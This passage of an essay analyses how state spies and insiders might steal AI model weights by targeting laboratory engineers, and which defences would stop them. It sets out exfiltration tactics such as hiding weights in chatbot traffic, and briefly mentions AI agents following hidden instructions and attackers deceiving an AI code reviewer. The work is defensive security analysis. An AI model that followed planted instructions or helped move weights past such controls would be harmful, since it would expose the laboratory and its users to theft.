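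People who accepted the invitation received a link to a page with a fake Microsoft login window. The page passed whatever they typed to the real Microsoft service and collected their password, second login code and session cookie. RBC-Ukraine reported that researchers had not confirmed any successful break-in. The targets worked on policy at think tanks, universities and law firms, but the same page would work on a laboratory engineer who used Microsoft's login and trusted the sender.

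### Insiders and false applicants

Other cases involve people who already worked for the company, so nobody had to hack them. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Group Tried to Phish Its Employees* (2024) reported. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

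On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reported that OpenAI's security staff found the device two days after he had allegedly plugged it into a television. Investigators found a second device in a bag at the office. They also alleged that he had asked AI chatbots about meeting rooms and executives' calendars. GCHQ's analysts once gathered this kind of detail about their targets by hand.

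OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. He was reportedly charged with intercepting conversations, not with working for a government, and a person's nationality isn't evidence of such work. But executives discussed research and product plans in that room, so someone could have learned valuable secrets there without accessing the network.

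Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they joined.

| Case | Method | Result on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees, May 2024 | Malicious email to work and personal addresses | Attempt; OpenAI says it failed |
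| AI policy experts, 2026 | False Anthropic employee and former officials | Attempt; no confirmed break-in, and no laboratory staff among the known targets |
| Anthropic job applicants | False identities | Attempts; number and success unknown |
| OpenAI meeting room, 2026 | Recorder allegedly hidden by an employee | Device found; no sign that weights, code or customer data were taken |
| Google, charged in 2024 | Theft by an engineer | Insider breach; a jury convicted him in January 2026 |

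None of these cases is a confirmed example of outsiders hacking a laboratory's administrator to steal a model, though weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cited reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

The laboratories evidently expect more serious attempts. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. Because Anthropic was racing its competitors, the delay is good evidence that it took the threat seriously, though it doesn't mean that anyone had tried to steal that model.

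### How capable an attacker should a laboratory expect?

RAND's 2024 report divides attacks into five tiers by the skill and resources behind them. The first covers amateurs, the second covers professionals looking for easy opportunities, and the third covers criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth covers standard operations by leading hacking institutions, such as state agencies, and the fifth covers the top-priority operations of the best of those institutions.

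RAND used these tiers to estimate who could carry out each of 38 kinds of attack. That number comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the RAND report. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* lists the theft of existing credentials as one of the nine categories of these attacks. RAND's estimates are averages of expert opinion, not measured rates of success. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and reported some significant disagreements.

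The tiers describe operations, not countries, so one agency may work at several levels. GCHQ's operation at Belgacom had a dedicated team and priority for resources, but it was one of three such projects. It probably belongs in the fourth tier. A state might therefore hack a laboratory's engineers even if stealing the model were not among its highest priorities.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since applied the same five tiers to research methods and listed 44 ways to steal them. The people they consulted rated human intelligence and other routes that exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every tier. A competitor with little hacking skill can learn something from a conference presentation or an indiscreet conversation. A security plan for research methods therefore has little reason to exclude less capable attackers. Copying a file of several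 terabytes from a guarded system is harder, so the attacker's skill should matter more there.

### Which states should American laboratories plan for?

China is the obvious candidate. It is the suspected source of the 2024 emails, and researchers have linked it to the 2026 campaign. North Korea is also a serious possibility, even if it only wants money. Laboratory engineers use the same public software as everyone else, so an infected package could give North Korean hackers a laboratory's credentials before they had considered attacking one.

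The United States government is a less likely hacker of American laboratories, because the NSA may not deliberately target Americans without prior authorisation and the government can pressure these companies openly. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) lists examples from Anthropic's prospectus. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Department of Defence designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Department of Commerce restricted exports of two models, so Anthropic disabled them for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions.

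These powers would not automatically give the government a copy of the weights, but they do make secret hacking a less attractive way to influence a company. Some laboratories also have close links with American intelligence, so an agency can start by asking them for information. Constantin reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that its board included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA.

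British intelligence has the skill to hack an American laboratory, and GCHQ hacked Belgacom even though Belgium is an ally. But GCHQ depends heavily on its partnership with the NSA, so it would need an unusually strong reason to attack an American laboratory. Friendly states outside the Five Eyes have less to lose. The export restrictions of June 2026 also gave them a stronger motive by showing how quickly a decision in Washington could cut their companies and ministries off from a model. An ally that cannot train a comparable model might want a stolen copy in case it loses access. Laboratories therefore have reason to include such states in their security plans, but the cases above contain no evidence that any of these states has tried to steal a model.

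### Laboratories outside the Five Eyes

For a laboratory in France or China, American and British agencies belong much nearer the top of the list. Its engineers, like Belgacom's, are mostly non-Americans working outside the United States, and American rules do little to protect them. A French laboratory such as Mistral should plan for both Chinese agencies and those of France's allies. A Chinese laboratory should expect interest from the NSA, which would want to know how capable China's models are and what the Chinese armed forces might do with them.

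This is an inference from how the agencies treated phone companies. The Snowden documents are older than Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, so they cannot show whether the agencies have hacked such laboratories.

DeepSeek and some other laboratories publish the weights of many of their models, and RAND noted that securing copies of a model has no value once the model is public. An intruder would want what these companies have not released, such as unfinished models, research plans and customer data. Researchers and the administrators of internal documents would be more useful targets than the engineers who run the public models.

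### Foreign nationals on staff

A foreign engineer at an American laboratory may face pressure from two governments. The engineer's home country may be able to threaten relatives or offer rewards, and may inspect the engineer's laptop during a visit. The United States controls the engineer's visa. Anthropic listed visa decisions affecting its staff among the forms of unfavourable treatment its public positions might bring, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that cites Politico. American surveillance rules may protect this engineer less than an American colleague, particularly on a trip abroad.

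These are reasons to help foreign staff resist pressure, but nationality is a poor guide to whom an attacker will choose. GCHQ picked Belgacom's engineers for their access, and its method worked without any disloyalty from them. If a laboratory took access to the weights away from engineers of one nationality, it would still have to give someone that access, and a hacker would target whoever received it.

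## Which protections would stop it?

An attacker has to complete all five steps, so a laboratory can stop the attack at any of them. The measures against the last two steps matter most because they can still work after the attacker has hacked an engineer, which a laboratory should assume will happen eventually.

### Step 1: give away less about who does what

A laboratory can ask its staff to leave the details of their access off LinkedIn, conference biographies and public code projects. An attacker learns much less from "engineer" than from "runs storage for the training cluster". This takes almost no effort and works best against attackers who start from public profiles, as the hackers who wrote to the open-source maintainers did.

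Nobody seems to have measured how much it helps to limit what engineers make public about their work. It would have done little against GCHQ, which found Belgacom's engineers through their internet addresses and cookies. Removing a detail also doesn't erase copies that other people have already made. And engineers need some public record of their work to find their next job, so many would resent a complete ban.

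Information inside the company probably deserves more attention. The on-call rota and the list of people who may approve access can save an intruder weeks of work. The attacker who hacked the LastPass engineer may have identified that engineer from documents obtained in an earlier break-in. A laboratory can restrict pages like the rota and the approver list to the people who use them.

### Step 2: keep private life and administration apart

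Attackers like personal accounts and devices because the employer doesn't protect them. The employer can make them much less useful to attackers by ensuring that nothing on them can be used to reach work systems. That means no work passwords in a personal password manager, no work logins on a home computer and no direct file transfers between personal and work devices.

Barring personal computers from work systems would have forced the attackers at LastPass and 3CX to find another way in. Belgacom had the reverse problem, because its engineers visited LinkedIn from their office computers.

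A written rule is not enough. Joyce advised companies not to build networks that rely on users to make the right decision, because "even the experts get it wrong", eWeek reported. A company can enforce the separation by accepting logins only from devices it manages, so that a correct password typed on an unknown computer fails. This is a modern version of the router access list that the NSA specialist described as an obstacle, and an attacker who controls an approved machine can get past either one.

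### Step 3: protect the machine that administrators use

A privileged access workstation is a locked-down computer used only for administration, with no ordinary web browsing or email. QUANTUM INSERT works only when the target visits a website, and most of the recent attacks require the target to open or install something. An attacker has few ways to compromise a machine that isn't used for either.

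Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, calls the opposite arrangement "browse-up" and treats it as a common design mistake. An administrator browses up by managing an important system from a device that is less trustworthy than the system. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI similarly advised telecom engineers to manage network equipment over a physically separate network, and never from the open internet.

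If Belgacom's engineers had worked this way, GCHQ's LinkedIn attack would have infected an ordinary office computer. GCHQ would then have needed to reach the locked-down computer from there, perhaps by tampering with a file that an engineer carried over. That is possible but much harder, and it gives the company another chance to notice the intrusion.

Locking down administrators' machines is difficult at an AI laboratory because the same people administer systems and write code. An engineer fixing a failed training run may need to read documentation, search for an error message and download a software package. If the locked-down machine allows none of this, the engineer will be tempted to use a less restricted laptop for the repair. The laboratory therefore needs a safe way to bring in code, and it must be quick enough that people use it.

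Ordinary work laptops need protection too. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs. This could have stopped the fake Teams component that gave hackers control of the Axios maintainer's machine. But Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". An approved program can carry malware, as 3CX's app did, and an approved code editor can run a malicious plug-in.

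Installing updates promptly fixes known flaws like the one in the LastPass engineer's media program. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to restrict access for any device that fell behind on important updates. Updates do not help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

### Step 4: make stolen credentials worth less

A hardware login key is a small device that stores a secret that never leaves it. When someone logs in, the key signs a challenge from the website, and the signature is valid only for that site's real address. A fake Microsoft page like the one TA419 used in 2026 can pass on a password and a six-digit code, but it cannot get a signature that the real Microsoft will accept. CISA has urged all organisations to adopt such logins since at least 2022.

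The evidence for these keys is unusually good. In 2018 Google told Krebs on Security that it knew of no employee, among more than 85,000, whose work account had been successfully phished since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. Google was reporting on its own record, and its claim covers fake login pages, not hacked computers. An attacker who has hacked the engineer's computer can wait for the engineer to log in and then steal the session token, as the Bybit thieves did. Shorter sessions reduce the damage. Some systems also tie the token to one device, which makes it useless elsewhere, but an attacker can still act through that device while the engineer is using it.

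The next measure is to remove standing access, which is permission that a person holds all the time. An engineer instead requests access for a particular task and loses it afterwards. At Anthropic, anyone who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who copies an engineer's credentials when the engineer has no temporary access may gain very little access from them.

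This protection depends on the approval system and the people who run it. An identity administrator who can change the approval rules effectively has standing access to the weights, even if they never open them. An intruder can also wait for the engineer to make a genuine request, or make one with a convincing reason. Colleagues who approve fifty requests a week without reading them will approve the intruder's too.

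### How much do smaller numbers and a second approval help?

An invented example shows why both are attractive. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance each year of compromising any given administrator, independently of the others. With 200 administrators, the chance that none is compromised in a year is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 87 percent.

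If each of *n* administrators has an independent chance *p* of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the attacker needs two, we subtract the chance that exactly one is compromised, which is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Invented example: 1% yearly chance each | Attacker needs one administrator | Attacker needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 200 administrators | 87% | 60% |
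| 20 administrators | 18% | 1.7% |

Requiring two people achieves little on its own when 200 people have access, because the attacker can use any two of them. Cutting the number of people with access to 20 helps more, and doing both reduces the risk by a factor of about 50.

Real attacks are less favourable to the defender because the administrators' risks are not independent. An attacker who used to spread effort over 200 people can concentrate it on 20. If that raises each person's yearly risk from 1 percent to about 9.6 percent, the chance that at least one is compromised is 87 percent again.

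An attacker can also use the first victim to reach a second, as happened at Belgacom. Someone who controls an engineer's computer can read the team's messages and send a file that colleagues will trust. If each victim among the 20 gives the attacker an even chance of compromising another, the risk that two are compromised rises from 1.7 percent to at least 9 percent.

A single event can compromise the whole team if everyone installs the same poisoned package or logs in through the same identity provider. A 2 percent annual chance of an event that compromised all 20 would by itself exceed the 1.7 percent in the table.

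The attacker also may not need to compromise the second person. Bybit's signers approved the theft because the page in front of them showed false information. A second approval is most useful when the approver works in another team, checks the request on a separate system, and knows enough about the task to refuse a bad request. The 1.7 percent is therefore best read as the result for a laboratory whose two approvers have nothing in common.

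### What the NSA did after Snowden

Snowden was a system administrator, so the NSA had to protect its own networks from people in the same job as those it had been hacking elsewhere. On 8 August 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, announced that the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90 percent, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013). ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators in wake of Prism scandal* gives the reduction as from about 1,000 people to 100. The Washington Times (2013) reported that automation and a new cloud system would do their work. Alexander also planned to require two people for access to certain data, according to the Reuters report as carried by the French site Theatrum Belli.

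Schneier (2013) immediately questioned the announcement in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*. He asked whether any administrator believed that a machine could do 90 percent of the job, and argued that an agency with so much computing power would always need thousands of trusted people to run its computers.

The best evidence of what followed is a 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*. The NSA had begun 40 security projects after the leaks, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had finished 34. The auditors examined the seven they thought most important.

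 The agency had fully or partly carried out four of them and failed to carry out the other three, as Government Executive (2017) summarised.

By December 2014, the NSA had sorted its administrators into tiers with different levels of access, according to the published copy of the NSA audit. It also introduced two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, and a second login check for some administrators. But the auditors found unlocked server racks inside the protected rooms at three of the four sites they visited, and the second login check did not cover all high-risk users.

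The NSA had the least success in reducing the number of people with privileged access. Before the leaks, it did not know how many there were. It had kept count in a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce. In 2013 it removed some users' access and made them apply to get it back, then treated the resulting count as a reduction. After that, the number rose steadily. The same thing happened with staff allowed to move data on removable media. The NSA had also not fully installed software to monitor what privileged users did.

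The audit contains no sign of a 90 percent cut, and the trend it describes makes one very unlikely. But it is still unclear exactly what happened to the 1,000 administrators, because the figures are redacted in the published copy and "privileged users" includes more people than administrators. The NSA replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time and that security had no "silver bullets". In 2019 its inspector general was still finding data centres without proper two-person controls, as Defense One (2019) reported.

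An AI laboratory is smaller than the NSA and can change faster. It can still make the same mistake if it announces a reduction before counting who has access, or if it counts job titles instead of permissions.

### Step 5: limit what an administrator can do inside

Even a small team with good approvals will sometimes lose an account to an attacker, so the infrastructure itself should restrict what an account can do. Google's approach is called Zero Touch Prod, after "production", the live systems that customers use. Google engineers explain in a book on secure systems that every change must be made by automation, checked in advance by software, or made through an emergency route that leaves a record.

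With a safe proxy, an engineer who wants to restart a server sends the request to an intermediate program. The proxy checks who is asking and whether the action is allowed, limits how many machines anyone can restart at once, and records the request. The server accepts instructions only from the proxy, so an intruder with the engineer's session can request a restart but cannot log in to the server and look around. The intruder also cannot use the session to copy model weights to an outside address unless someone has built a command for that.

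Google estimated that this approach could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages it assessed. The company classified a sample of its reports on past outages and applied the result to the rest, according to slides by Wolafka (2019). The savings were well above the cost of adopting the system, so it is one of the few protections here that may pay for itself. But the estimate covers outages, most of which come from mistakes, and does not measure how many intruders the system would stop. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) names malicious insiders as one of the risks the system addresses but gives no separate figure for them.

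*How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley, 2022) describes automating most operations while keeping a way to make manual changes, because automation cannot handle every incident. This emergency route is the obvious weak point. An intruder could use it too, so any use of it should alert somebody immediately. The people who write the automation become the new administrators, and the accounts it runs under become targets too.

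The same limits suit AI agents. Google's *AI in SRE* describes guardrails for agents that now change the company's production systems. An agent that can use only a short list of reviewed commands does much less harm if it finds a password or follows hidden instructions.

#### Encryption that operators cannot undo

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the computer can then copy them. Confidential computing partly solves this problem. The people who maintain the machine can still switch it off, but they cannot read the model, because the processor keeps the contents of its memory encrypted with a key that never leaves the chip. A separate server releases the key that decrypts the weights only after the chip proves, with a signed statement, that it is running an approved program.

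This method is especially useful when a laboratory rents computers from its competitors, as Anthropic does. RAND recommended it in 2024. It depends on the chips being secure, though, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware, particularly when they had physical access to it. The laboratory must also trust anyone who can approve a new program or change the key server's rules, because those people can get at the weights.

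Research makes it harder still, because engineers debugging a half-trained model may need to inspect its numbers directly. In February 2026, Anthropic's candidate projects included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). In April it chose two other projects.

#### Limits on outgoing data

A laboratory can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic considers this its most distinctive control because it relies on the model's size.

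In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish unnoticed. By a rough calculation, making a two-terabyte theft take a year would require keeping the total outbound flow near 0.5 megabits per second, or about 60,000 characters of plain text per second. A cluster used only for training might manage with that. A popular chatbot sends its customers far more, so a thief could try to hide pieces of the model in traffic that looks like answers. A thief could also shrink the file first by storing the model's numbers less precisely.

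The limit therefore has to apply to each kind of traffic and each destination, not just to the total. It does not protect research secrets.

The strongest version is to disconnect the network altogether. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built prototypes to test how much isolation would slow people down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had spent less effort on the corresponding physical security. Exceptions can also weaken isolation. Anthropic's plans included "green lines", or limited remote connections, which an attacker would look for first.

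#### Noticing the intruder

Belgacom didn't notice GCHQ's intrusion for two years, so detection deserves as much attention as prevention. One inexpensive method is to plant fake model weights that no employee has a reason to open, and to raise an alarm when someone does. Anthropic included these in its 2024 plans. Employees would open the files only by mistake, so false alarms are rare. However, a spy who has studied an engineer's habits may avoid the fake weights by copying those habits.

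### Which attackers have the laboratories promised to stop?

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4. The protections involved more than 100 new controls. Security and related roles made up 5.2 percent of its staff.

The exclusions matter more here than the number of controls. Anthropic aimed to stop "most attackers", including criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and "sophisticated" insiders. It defined "sophisticated" by access, not skill, so the term covers anyone who has continuous access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them.

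An operation like GCHQ's at Belgacom therefore falls outside the standard. The standard should cover a criminal gang hacking one of Anthropic's cluster engineers, because gangs are in scope, but it would not cover the same attack by an intelligence agency. It also would not cover an engineer who chose to steal the weights. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, as Anthropic acknowledges in its list of changes.

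An exclusion means only that Anthropic did not claim its defences would be enough against these attackers. Per-task approval and limits on outgoing data would still obstruct a spy as well as a criminal.

RAND's scale of five security levels helps to compare such claims. Each level is meant to withstand the attackers in the tier of the same number, so only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop leading state agencies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts leading AI companies at roughly level 3. That is an outsider's judgement, and in its 2025 standard Anthropic promised less protection against insiders than level 3 requires.

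OpenAI described a similar set of measures in 2024. Access to its sensitive research models required approval from several people, permissions could expire, and its research network could connect only to approved internet addresses. OpenAI did not say which attackers these measures were meant to stop. In 2025, Google DeepMind tied its plans to RAND's scale, recommending security in line with level 4 for models that could automate AI research. That recommendation is for future models and does not show how the company protects its current ones.

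Level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach it and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's work on isolated networks is one of the few public attempts to find out what such security would involve.

Anthropic's formal promises have meanwhile become more cautious. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten that February, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry-wide recommendations. It now aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but much of the list is not public. Withholding those items is a reasonable precaution against helping attackers, though it prevents outsiders from checking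 whether the list covers the people who run the infrastructure.

Attackers can also get in through a lab's suppliers. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to use controls equivalent to its own. According to attacksurfaceai, a group of unauthorised users still reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access given to an outside contractor. Reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights, but the group did not have to go through Anthropic's own staff.

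### What security costs the research

Every approval takes time, and researchers at a laboratory compete with rivals who may have fewer rules. Anthropic has tested how much isolated networks slow its work but has not published the result. It has tried to make other measures less burdensome, for instance by using Claude to help review routine code changes so that people can concentrate on sensitive ones. This saves time, but an attacker could try to deceive Claude as well as the human reviewers.

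These protections burden on-call engineers, who will notice every extra step, more than researchers who work through a restricted interface and may hardly notice that the weights file is out of reach. It makes sense to put the strictest rules on the few actions that expose a whole model, and to measure how often people go around them. In 2025, Anthropic listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, which suggests that its controls still had some.

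### Watching employees at work

Anthropic wants to have an "eyes on everything" monitoring system by January 2027. It would keep central records of all the company's critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI models. The company had already extended its monitoring to most internal use of its most capable agents after the summer's security incidents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

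There is a good case for monitoring accounts, because an intruder using a hacked account looks like its owner until they do something unusual, and only records can reveal that. But the same records could identify an employee who is preparing to complain about safety. Schneier said of the NSA in 2013 that some administrators would always be whistleblowers. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation and expanded its internal reporting channels in 2026. A laboratory could add a technical safeguard by keeping its reporting channels outside the monitoring system and requiring two people to approve any search of a named employee's records.

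Monitoring should also be limited to work devices. A company that puts its software on an engineer's family computer will collect messages from a partner and children who never agreed to it, which the British code calls collateral intrusion.

### Should staff know that they are targets?

A laboratory that knows spies target people in certain jobs should tell those people, preferably before they accept the job. They bear part of the risk, since an attacker may read their private messages or go through a relative's computer, and higher pay doesn't make up for a danger they weren't told about. Warnings also improve security, as when open-source maintainers compared suspicious messages in 2026.

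A company should tell an engineer when somebody has hacked a home computer, though it may have reasons to delay or shorten the warning during an investigation. A specific warning might reveal how the company or a government found out, and constant alarms make people anxious or teach them to ignore the next one.

Warning engineers without helping them would mostly shift the blame onto them. A laboratory cannot expect an engineer to defend a home network against an intelligence agency. It could pay for hardware keys for personal accounts, a router that updates itself, and a specialist who will check the family's devices on request. It could offer the same to engineers' partners, whose accounts may be easier to attack. The help should be voluntary, and the specialist should not report what they find to the engineer's manager. Otherwise the people with the most to hide, who are also the easiest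 to blackmail, will be the least likely to ask for it.

The laboratory should also make it safe for engineers to report their mistakes. The engineer who opened the malicious file is often the first person who could know about the attack. If reporting it means being fired, the engineer has a strong reason to wait, which gives the intruder more time. Removing standing access also helps, because it protects the company from its engineers' mistakes and makes each engineer a less valuable target.
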